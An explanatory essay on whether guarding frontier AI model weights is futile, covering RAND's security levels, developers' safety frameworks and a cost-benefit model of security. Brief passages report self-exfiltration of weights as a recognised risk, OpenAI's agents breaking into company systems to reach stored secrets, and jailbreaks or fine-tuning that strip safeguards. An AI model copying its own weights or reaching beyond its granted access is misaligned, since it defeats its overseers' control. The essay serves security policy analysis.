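# Do Open-Weight Releases, Distillation and Leaked Know-How Make Securing AI Model Weights Pointless?

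## Model weights, and the argument that guarding them is futile

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a token) that could come next. The weights start out more or less random. The training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. When training ends, the developer has a fixed list of numbers in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

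Weight security means the measures that stop people, or the model itself, from copying or altering the weights without permission. The definition includes the model because developers now treat self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control, as a risk. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists it among eight risk pathways in its August 2026 risk report, according to a commentary by thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most of the concern is about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time. Some people in and around AI companies nevertheless think that guarding even these weights achieves little, because much the same capability spreads in other ways.

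### An expensive file that is cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That money pays for processors, data and engineering. A thief avoids these costs because a copy of the weights works as well as the original. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, or layout of the model's layers, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

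The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. Frontier models take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the only connection out of the building carries one megabit per second, the same terabyte takes about three months, and someone may notice the transfer before it finishes.

A developer's customers get much less than the weights file. They send requests to a model and receive its outputs through an interface called an API, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Every request passes through the developer's safeguards: the model's training to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and checks on accounts. The developer can repair a fault for all users at once, or shut a user out. In 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's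 models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had taken the weights; if somebody had, Anthropic could not have cut off their access. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

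### Three substitutes for theft

In this debate, a substitute is a way to get much the same capability without stealing the weights. A model's capability lead is how long the best available substitute takes to match that model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Most are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its service. Downloading an open-weight model gives a person everything that stealing its weights would. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can neither withdraw access to downloadable weights nor monitor their use. Hosting sites can remove a file, but copies survive elsewhere. The best models are still closed.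 In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated their lead over the top open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many requests through its API and trains the student to produce similar answers. This does not involve copying the teacher's weights, but RAND still counts distillation as a way of attacking them, since its report covers "theft, copying, or mimicry". From its third security level upward, the report recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make. By RAND's definition, then, securing weights includes preventing others from training a substitute. RAND separately lists model extraction, which aims to calculate the actual weights from the outputs. Researchers have recovered part of the weights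 of several OpenAI models this way, but RAND's experts gave views on extracting a whole model that ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Developers now report distillation as abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among seven areas of harm, along with cyber operations and fraud.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a change to the architecture or a better training recipe. It can be small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. Many more people need to know such things than need to read the weights. In a later report on these insights, RAND judges them harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely, though it does not think the task hopeless. Whoever acquires an insight still needs computing power, data and staff to train a model,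 but the insight makes that training cheaper or the result better.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a company guards its weights uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, armed break-in and military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

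RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, from amateurs to the most capable states running top-priority operations. With the experts' help, it scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only ordinary protections. It judged eight vectors probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company preparing only for criminals could overlook them. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the matching class of attacker.

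| Level | Attackers it should thwart | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software designed to resist copying |
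| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed in principle about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

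### What developers have reached, and what attackers have taken

Little is publicly known about where developers stand on this scale, and most of it is second-hand. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives the rating as below level 3. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

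The rating is at least consistent with what Anthropic publishes about itself. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also excludes state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and states that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. Less is known about the rest of the industry. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to security against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and that others had made no public commitment.

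In the same report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have been confirmed in the year since. RAND, however, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model of the day, and perhaps a second, and cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The press described both as leaks rather than break-ins, which may be why the report does not count them as thefts.

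The lack of publicly reported weight thefts is weaker evidence of security than it may seem, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intruders have also reached other sensitive assets at AI companies. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. Some weeks earlier, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) described how OpenAI's own AI agents penetrated the company's systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets. In computing, "secrets" usually means passwords and keys, and RAND lists exposed credentials as one of the ordinary steps towards reaching the weights.

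### The argument in premises

People seldom set out the case against weight security in full. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Capability close to that of a guarded frontier model reaches attackers anyway, through open-weight releases, distillation or leaked know-how.
2. What attackers get by those routes serves them about as well as the stolen weights would.
3. So weight security prevents little harm. (From 1 and 2.)
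4. Strong weight security is expensive.
5. So strong weight security is not worth its cost. (From 3 and 4.)

Once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies of it plainly has no value, as RAND accepts. The futility argument extends this reasoning from the identical model to a similar one, so its strength depends on how similar the substitute is, how soon it arrives and who can use it. If the substitute arrives ten months after the guarded model, weight security has delayed an attacker by ten months, and whether theft would have done "little harm" depends on what the attacker could have done in that time. The first two premises also have to be true of the same attacker. A criminal group can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it cannot do much with a training recipe unless it can also pay for a training run.

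Premise 4 holds for some security levels but hardly for others. Many organisations already have most of the SL1 and SL2 measures, and a company would want multifactor authentication to protect its payroll even without a model to guard. But at SL4, RAND expects significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency, and some of the SL5 work could take years. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the December assessments, likewise warns that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to the step from roughly SL3, where the two best-known developers reportedly are, to SL4 and SL5. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees an error in the opposite direction. According to Faisal's account of the *Financial Times* report, she pointed to a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and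 what they spend on cybersecurity.

Two other claims often accompany this argument, and each needs different evidence. One is that strong weight security is infeasible. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Someone can believe that and still think the weights are immensely worth protecting. It is a reason to fund research into better defences, or to hesitate before training a model that nobody can guard, and it doesn't weaken the case for using SL3 to stop criminals. A working SL5 data centre would refute the infeasibility claim but not the futility argument, which is that the effort would be wasted even if it succeeded.

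The other claim is that weight security helps only if every developer adopts it. If two companies have equally capable models and one is careless, an attacker will steal from the careless one, and the careful one will have gained little for its money. A similar concern about collective action appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which puts its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate part. The natural remedy for this unequal protection is a common standard or a law. The futility argument, if it is sound, counts against a common standard too, because rivals would still publish weights and engineers would still change jobs however well every closed developer guarded its files.

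## What developers' safety frameworks say about weight security when rivals have less

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out the protections it will apply once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI.

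Several developers have written exceptions to their weight security commitments into their safety frameworks, for differing reasons. Some point out that comparable models already exist, which is the basis of the argument that securing weights is futile. Others hold that strong security helps only if the whole industry adopts it, that nobody can yet achieve it, or that it costs too much. None of these developers concludes, as the security engineer Alec Muffett does, that securing weights is pointless.

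### Google's recommended levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, beyond which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. For each threshold, Google recommends a minimum level of weight security for the whole field and explains why. The framework uses RAND's security levels but adopts only their goals, so SL3 here means security that should stop the attackers RAND had in mind for that level, whatever measures the developer uses.

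Google also adds a level called SL2+, which supplements SL2 with measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. These are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns much the same attackers to SL3, so SL2+ is an attempt to defend against some of them without meeting all of SL3's requirements. The table compares the current recommendations with those in version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

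| What the model can do | Level in 2025 | Level in 2026 | Google's reasoning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks | SL2 | SL2+ | States may want the weights, but defenders can automate too, so the cost to innovation of higher security is probably not warranted |
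| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No threshold | SL2+ | The harm would unfold slowly, and society has other defences |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | SL3 | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting consequences |
| Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google | SL4 | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous capabilities |

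Google changed several thresholds between the two versions, so the rows match only roughly. For example, the 2025 weapons threshold covered only help to people with few resources.

Most of Google's reasons for recommending no more than SL2+ are unrelated to substitutes. In the weapons case, Google compares the people who would benefit from stolen weights with the people who could steal them. An amateur with an unrestricted model might be dangerous, but is unlikely to be able to break into Google. This reasoning has a gap, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and the amateur could then simply download them. Google grants that a leak would be highly damaging, but it bases its recommended level on who is likely to steal the weights.

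For cyber attacks, Google weighs the benefit of stronger security against the burden it imposes. It accepts that well-resourced states, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, might want a model that could help with such attacks, but it still recommends SL2+ because it expects defenders to adapt. At the threshold for accelerating research, Google gives another reason to avoid burdensome security. It says the acceleration will come more from whole systems of models and workflows than from the weights alone. Google recommends exceptional security, even though it would substantially slow innovation, only for a model that could replace its research teams, and it insists that the whole field must adopt the same measure.

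### Exceptions for comparable models

Under its framework's rules for accepting risk, Google can continue with a model past a critical threshold without reaching the recommended security level if it judges the existing security adequate on other grounds. Google gives the example of security that matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. These alternatives apply at every critical threshold, including the one for which Google recommends SL4.

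Under the matching test, if Google trained a model able to automate its research teams and a rival already had a similar model at SL2, Google could keep its own model at SL2 and treat the security risk as acceptable. This makes some sense, since an attacker who can take the rival's weights has little need of Google's. But a weakly guarded closed model is a substitute only once someone has stolen it, and until then a second one gives attackers another chance to get the capability. The test compares levels of protection, and it covers both this case and that of an open-weight model, which an attacker can simply download.

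It also includes nothing that would raise security. If two developers each applied it to the other, both could keep their security at the level of the less careful one indefinitely.

Google may also adjust a recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". In that case, Google writes, the "marginal benefit of higher security is limited". This is the closest the current Google and Anthropic frameworks come to the argument that securing weights is pointless. The passage leaves unclear whether "publicly available" includes models that anyone can use through an API but whose weights are not public.

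In Google's 2025 version, the equivalent test concerned comparable models that were widely available and "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". If many people had used a similar model without severe consequences, perhaps the capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. Under the 2026 wording, only the rival model's security matters, because the justification is now that the capability is already exposed. A widely available model that had contributed to a catastrophe would have failed the 2025 test, but it could meet the 2026 one if its weights were poorly guarded.

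The rules on misuse in the 2025 version had no matching test, but they were subject to a broader reservation, since removed, that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Between the two versions, Google raised its security recommendations for weapons and cyber attacks, and replaced a general escape clause with more specific ones. It also says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so it does not necessarily use the exceptions it allows itself.

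Google reasons about rivals in the same way when it decides whether to release a model that could be misused. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, it considers the added risk of releasing its own to be low. Its list of release factors for models that automate AI research leaves out this comparison with rivals, but a matching comparison still applies to the security of their weights. Google explains in a footnote that deploying models in the two categories could cause severe harm in different ways, whereas protecting the weights generally helps with both. This explains why the release rules differ, but not why a rival's poor security should excuse weaker protection for a model whose theft, by Google's own account, could be catastrophic.

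OpenAI attached more conditions to a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It first had to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's equivalent test does not require a public notice or stronger protection than the rival's. OpenAI issued new rules in late 2026, so these conditions may not reflect its current position.

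Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 built the comparison into its definition of the highest risk category. A model belonged there only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If an attacker could carry out the scenario equally well with existing tools, the model did not qualify, and the strictest protections did not apply. This approach has an advantage over an exception added afterwards, because the developer has to ask what the model adds in a particular scenario instead of comparing general capability. But the result depends on the date of the assessment. A model might uniquely enable an attack in March but no longer do so in December, and a thief who stole it in March could have used it for those nine months.

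### Security that works only if everyone adopts it

Google adds that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier field applies them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". The sentence is the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions of its framework. It describes a collective-action problem that calls for a common standard, and Google does address its recommendations to the whole field.

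Anthropic has reorganised its entire framework around the same problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ended that arrangement. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

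Anthropic's own plans for weight security diverge from its recommendations between roughly SL3 and SL4. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft and expects to meet that standard itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. For its own models at that point, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses.

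It again recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, along with insider controls that would bind even the chief executive. For these models, the company plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of important development work that AI systems would search for threats. The company plans to work towards strong security but does not promise to have it before such a model exists.

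Anthropic's explanation is that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. This argument is about the harm of falling behind, and it doesn't imply that stolen weights would be of little use to a thief. Anthropic would have no reason to recommend SL4 to the industry if it thought weight theft was harmless.

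Anthropic's recommendation would tie the security requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, rather than fix it at one level. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. A wide international agreement could therefore lower the requirement for everyone, but a single powerful state outside it would keep the requirement high.

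An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
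- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

Google's matching test can lower what it requires of itself when rivals are careless, while Anthropic's commitments raise what it requires of itself when rivals are careful or absent. But neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies to the situation Anthropic worries about in its policy, in which several developers have highly capable models and at least one protects its model badly. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which scenario it is in.

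Anthropic's own rules let it justify going ahead partly by the risk that other developers create anyway, but it must then publish what it knows about their capabilities and protections and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that reasoning plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

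The gap between recommendation and practice became more concrete on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic filed an amended prospectus stating that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models. According to a document published the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had probably not met the threshold itself. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

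Anthropic's policy already recommends that the industry have security of about SL4 at this threshold. Disputed press reports place the company at or just below SL3. If they are right, Anthropic falls short of its own recommendation, though it has not broken any promise in the current policy.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke an earlier promise by rewriting the policy. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, replies in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause.

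### Difficulty, cost and the choice of priorities

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives a second reason, which is that stronger protections may not be feasible. Anthropic says it put its present protections in place at a reasonable cost, but that the stronger ones in its earlier policy might prove "outright impossible" without collective action. As an example, it cites RAND's statement that SL5 is not currently achievable. This supports Anthropic's point less than it seems to, because the level that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4, not SL5.

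Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. He doubts that Anthropic should do either unilaterally. He also rejects calling this a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This view is more pessimistic than the policy he helped to write, which presents collective action as the remedy.

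Under the old commitments, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but the example shows how a security requirement that a developer cannot meet may distort its risk assessments as well as delay its work.

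Karnofsky then writes in the 2026 essay that it is no longer obvious to him that protecting model weights is the best aspect of security to prioritise. He still considers it extremely important, but now has a better sense of how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers, and he takes responsibility for having stressed them in particular. In March 2025, the 80,000 Hours podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) had introduced his contribution by suggesting that humanity's future might depend on information security.

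Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's own security work. To reach its current security standard, the company focused on a few measures, mainly limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks this was a fairly good bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of threats. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even a sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data.

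This argument is about how best to use limited security staff, so it can hold even if no substitute for the weights exists. A company with a fixed number of security engineers may reduce risk more by fixing ordinary weaknesses than by defending its weights against an intelligence agency. It is less clear how much these two goals compete for engineers' time. RAND's list of attacks on weights includes unpatched software and stolen passwords, so many of the small improvements Karnofsky wants would also protect the weights. The goals conflict mainly at RAND's higher security levels, where it calls for measures, such as isolated networks, that serve few other purposes.

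Other frameworks also openly mention the drawbacks of security. Google's mentions drawbacks for innovation at all but one of its thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework promised to protect models in its most dangerous category against hacking and theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording would let commercial considerations limit security for the models Meta considered most dangerous. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 instead set a limit by type of attacker, aiming for security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who was not acting for a state.

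### Distillation and departing staff

Neither Google nor Anthropic gives distillation as a reason to guard weights less. Google's current framework does not discuss distillation. Anthropic's original policy promised to protect even its less dangerous models against it. The company withdrew that promise in October 2024, explaining that those models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities and that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Like Anthropic, xAI treated distillation as an attack to prevent. Its 2025 framework described measures against large-scale distillation of its models' reasoning because distillation could let others reproduce advanced capabilities cheaply.

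The policies also do not cite the movement of staff between companies as a reason. They mention employees mainly as possible thieves or saboteurs. By Anthropic's account, its October 2024 plans also called for limiting which employees could see its training techniques and the settings of its training runs. According to Zinner, Anthropic justified redactions in its August 2026 risk report by saying it needed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Both measures make sense only if Anthropic thinks that know-how is worth protecting and has not all leaked already.

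Anthropic has, however, argued in one case that bypassing its own model's safeguards can substitute for stealing the weights. When it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model. It considered them more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

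That reasoning depends on jailbreaks remaining easier than theft, and Anthropic has worked hard to make them difficult. Karnofsky credits the company's policy with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks for the most dangerous uses than they would otherwise have been. As jailbreaks get harder, attackers gain more by stealing the weights instead, which weakens the case for leaving insiders out of the standard.

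## How to work out what weight security is worth when substitutes exist

Google's framework holds that higher security brings limited marginal benefit when comparable models have weaker protection. How limited depends on how far the security lowers the chance of theft, how much more harm a thief could do with the stolen weights than with the best substitute, and how long that advantage would last. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

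> benefit = (chance of theft without the measure − chance with it) × extra harm per month × months until a substitute matches

Economists have long treated security spending in a similar way. Gordon and Loeb (2002), cited in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), weighed investment in security against the probability of a breach. The debate about AI models adds a comparison with a substitute, which affects the last two terms.

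### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and that a thief could do 10 more units of harm a month with the stolen weights than with the best substitute. The units can be lives, dollars or anything else, as long as the measure's cost can be expressed in them too. If a substitute will match the model in six months, the expected harm avoided is 0.2 × 10 × 6, or 12 units. With a two-month lead it is 4 units, and with a 24-month lead it is 48. A measure that costs 8 units is therefore worth buying if the lead is six or 24 months, but not if it is two.

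The example assumes that the theft happens on the first day. If it is equally likely at any point in the six months, the thief has on average three months of advantage left, and the benefit falls to 6 units. Substitutes also improve gradually, so a careful estimate would treat each month separately. The estimate of extra harm also has to include harm that outlasts the lead. For example, a state that used stolen weights to speed up its own AI research might stay ahead long after a public model had matched the stolen one.

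Each kind of attacker needs its own calculation, because a criminal group and an intelligence agency differ in what they could do with a model and in which substitutes they can use. The total benefit of security is the sum across all kinds of attacker.

The value of stolen weights also depends on how much the model costs to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if developers stopped increasing the computing power used for training and instead used 100 times as much each time they ran a model. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold each year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would cost far more than the training at anything like the scale of today's leading services.

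This lowers the extra harm from attackers who want to use a model heavily, but it does much less to lower the harm from someone who needs a few hundred answers about one weapon. Ord also describes a possibility in which developers run models at great length during training, then train new models to give the resulting answers directly. Anyone who stole the new models' weights would benefit from all that computation without having to run it.

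### When the benefit falls to zero

The benefit is a product, so it is zero only if one of its factors is zero. It is zero if the measure does nothing to prevent theft, but that is a separate argument, that security is infeasible. The futility argument holds only if the extra harm or the lead is zero. The extra harm is zero only if the substitute is as capable as the stolen model, as free of safeguards, and available to the same attacker. The lead is zero only if the substitute is available as soon as the stolen model would be. A substitute that falls short on any of these points leaves some benefit, though perhaps a small one.

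An open-weight model counts as "as capable" only if it is as capable of the harm in question. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that developers filter hazardous material out of the training data. It cites recent studies in which filtering made the dangerous capability much harder to restore later, without reducing performance on unrelated tasks. An open-weight model built this way could match a closed one on general benchmarks and still be a poor substitute for it when the user wants to make a weapon. Filtering isn't a complete defence, since a user can supply the missing information from elsewhere.

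Safeguards built in after training make less difference. According to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of further training can often remove an open-weight model's refusals. But the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so an amateur may not be able to use one even though the download is free. A professional team can make this easier for amateurs by stripping the safeguards and publishing the modified model.

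The lead lasts until the attacker can use the substitute, which may be well after it is announced. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. An attacker who needed an unrestricted copy could not use GLM-5.3 as a substitute until the weights were published.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, turns the zero-benefit case into an official rule. Signatories must guard against the theft of models that pose systemic risk, unless a model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google's because it does not apply when the substitute is a rival's badly guarded closed model or an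 open-weight model that is only equally capable.

The exemption mostly passes the tests of access and timing because the better model is already public. It is weaker on the comparison of capabilities. A closed model could be worse than an open-weight one in most respects but better at one dangerous task, particularly if the open-weight developer had filtered its training data. The commitment does not specify whether to compare the models overall or on dangerous tasks.

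### Five equal rivals and one clear leader

The calculation so far leaves out other closed developers. The same formula can test the common claim that a single developer's security is worth little unless the rest of the industry matches it.

In this example, five developers have equally capable closed models. A determined thief has a 30% chance of stealing any one developer's weights, or 10% if that developer adopts the measure. The thief needs only one model, and might attack the weakest developer alone or try all five. The table gives the thief's chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent.

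| Developers that adopt the measure | Thief attacks only the weakest | Thief tries all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% |
| One | 30% | 78% |
| Four | 30% | 54% |
| All five | 10% | 41% |

With a six-month lead over public substitutes and 10 units of extra harm a month, the first of five developers to adopt the measure prevents no harm if the thief attacks only the weakest developer, and 2.9 units if the thief tries all five. The claim therefore holds fairly well among equals. But the fifth developer to adopt it prevents 12 units in the first case and 7.9 in the second. Security is worth more to each developer the more widely others have adopted it, so a common standard can be worth its cost even when a lone effort is not.

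Economists call this problem interdependent security. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) recounts that Kunreuther and Heal introduced the idea to study why airlines might invest too little in checking baggage. One party's investment also protects the others, and because it gets no reward for that, it spends less than would be best for all. The usual remedies are to require the investment or to attach rewards and penalties to it. AI developers with equal models may have a worse version of the problem, since a company that improves its security can send the thief to a rival. The company still has a commercial reason to improve its security, because doing so keeps its own product from being copied, but the public may gain nothing.

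Cheaper security would help most at the developers with the weakest security, because they largely determine a thief's chances. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues for sharing the cost. He accepts that a company only months ahead of its rivals could not tolerate a measure that halved the speed of its research. He proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for well-documented software that lets staff use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. He also wants them to fund processors that protect weights while a model is running. Such processors were not yet practical for full-size models when he wrote.

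The result is different if one developer has a clear lead, because a thief who robs any of the others gets only an inferior model. If the leader is six months ahead of everyone, its security measure is worth the full 12 units, however careless the other four are.

In practice the leader may be only a little ahead. Suppose that its nearest closed rival is two months behind and has a 30% chance of losing its weights as soon as it catches up, while open-weight models are six months behind. For the first two months, the leader's measure has its full value of 4 units. For the other four, it helps only if the rival's weights are still safe. The chance of that is 70%, so those months add 5.6 units instead of 8, for a total of 9.6. Even if the rival were certain to lose its weights, 4 units would remain. When he wrote his essay, Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead in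 the main area of competition. With a lead that short, a rival's carelessness reduces the value of the leader's own security but doesn't eliminate it.

### When developers measure themselves against one another

Equal rivals undervalue security when each does this calculation alone. Suppose there are only two, and the thief attacks whichever is weaker. If only one adopts the measure, the thief turns to the other, and the chance of theft stays at 30%. Each company can correctly report that its own security would prevent no harm, so neither adopts the measure, although adopting it together would be worth 12 units.

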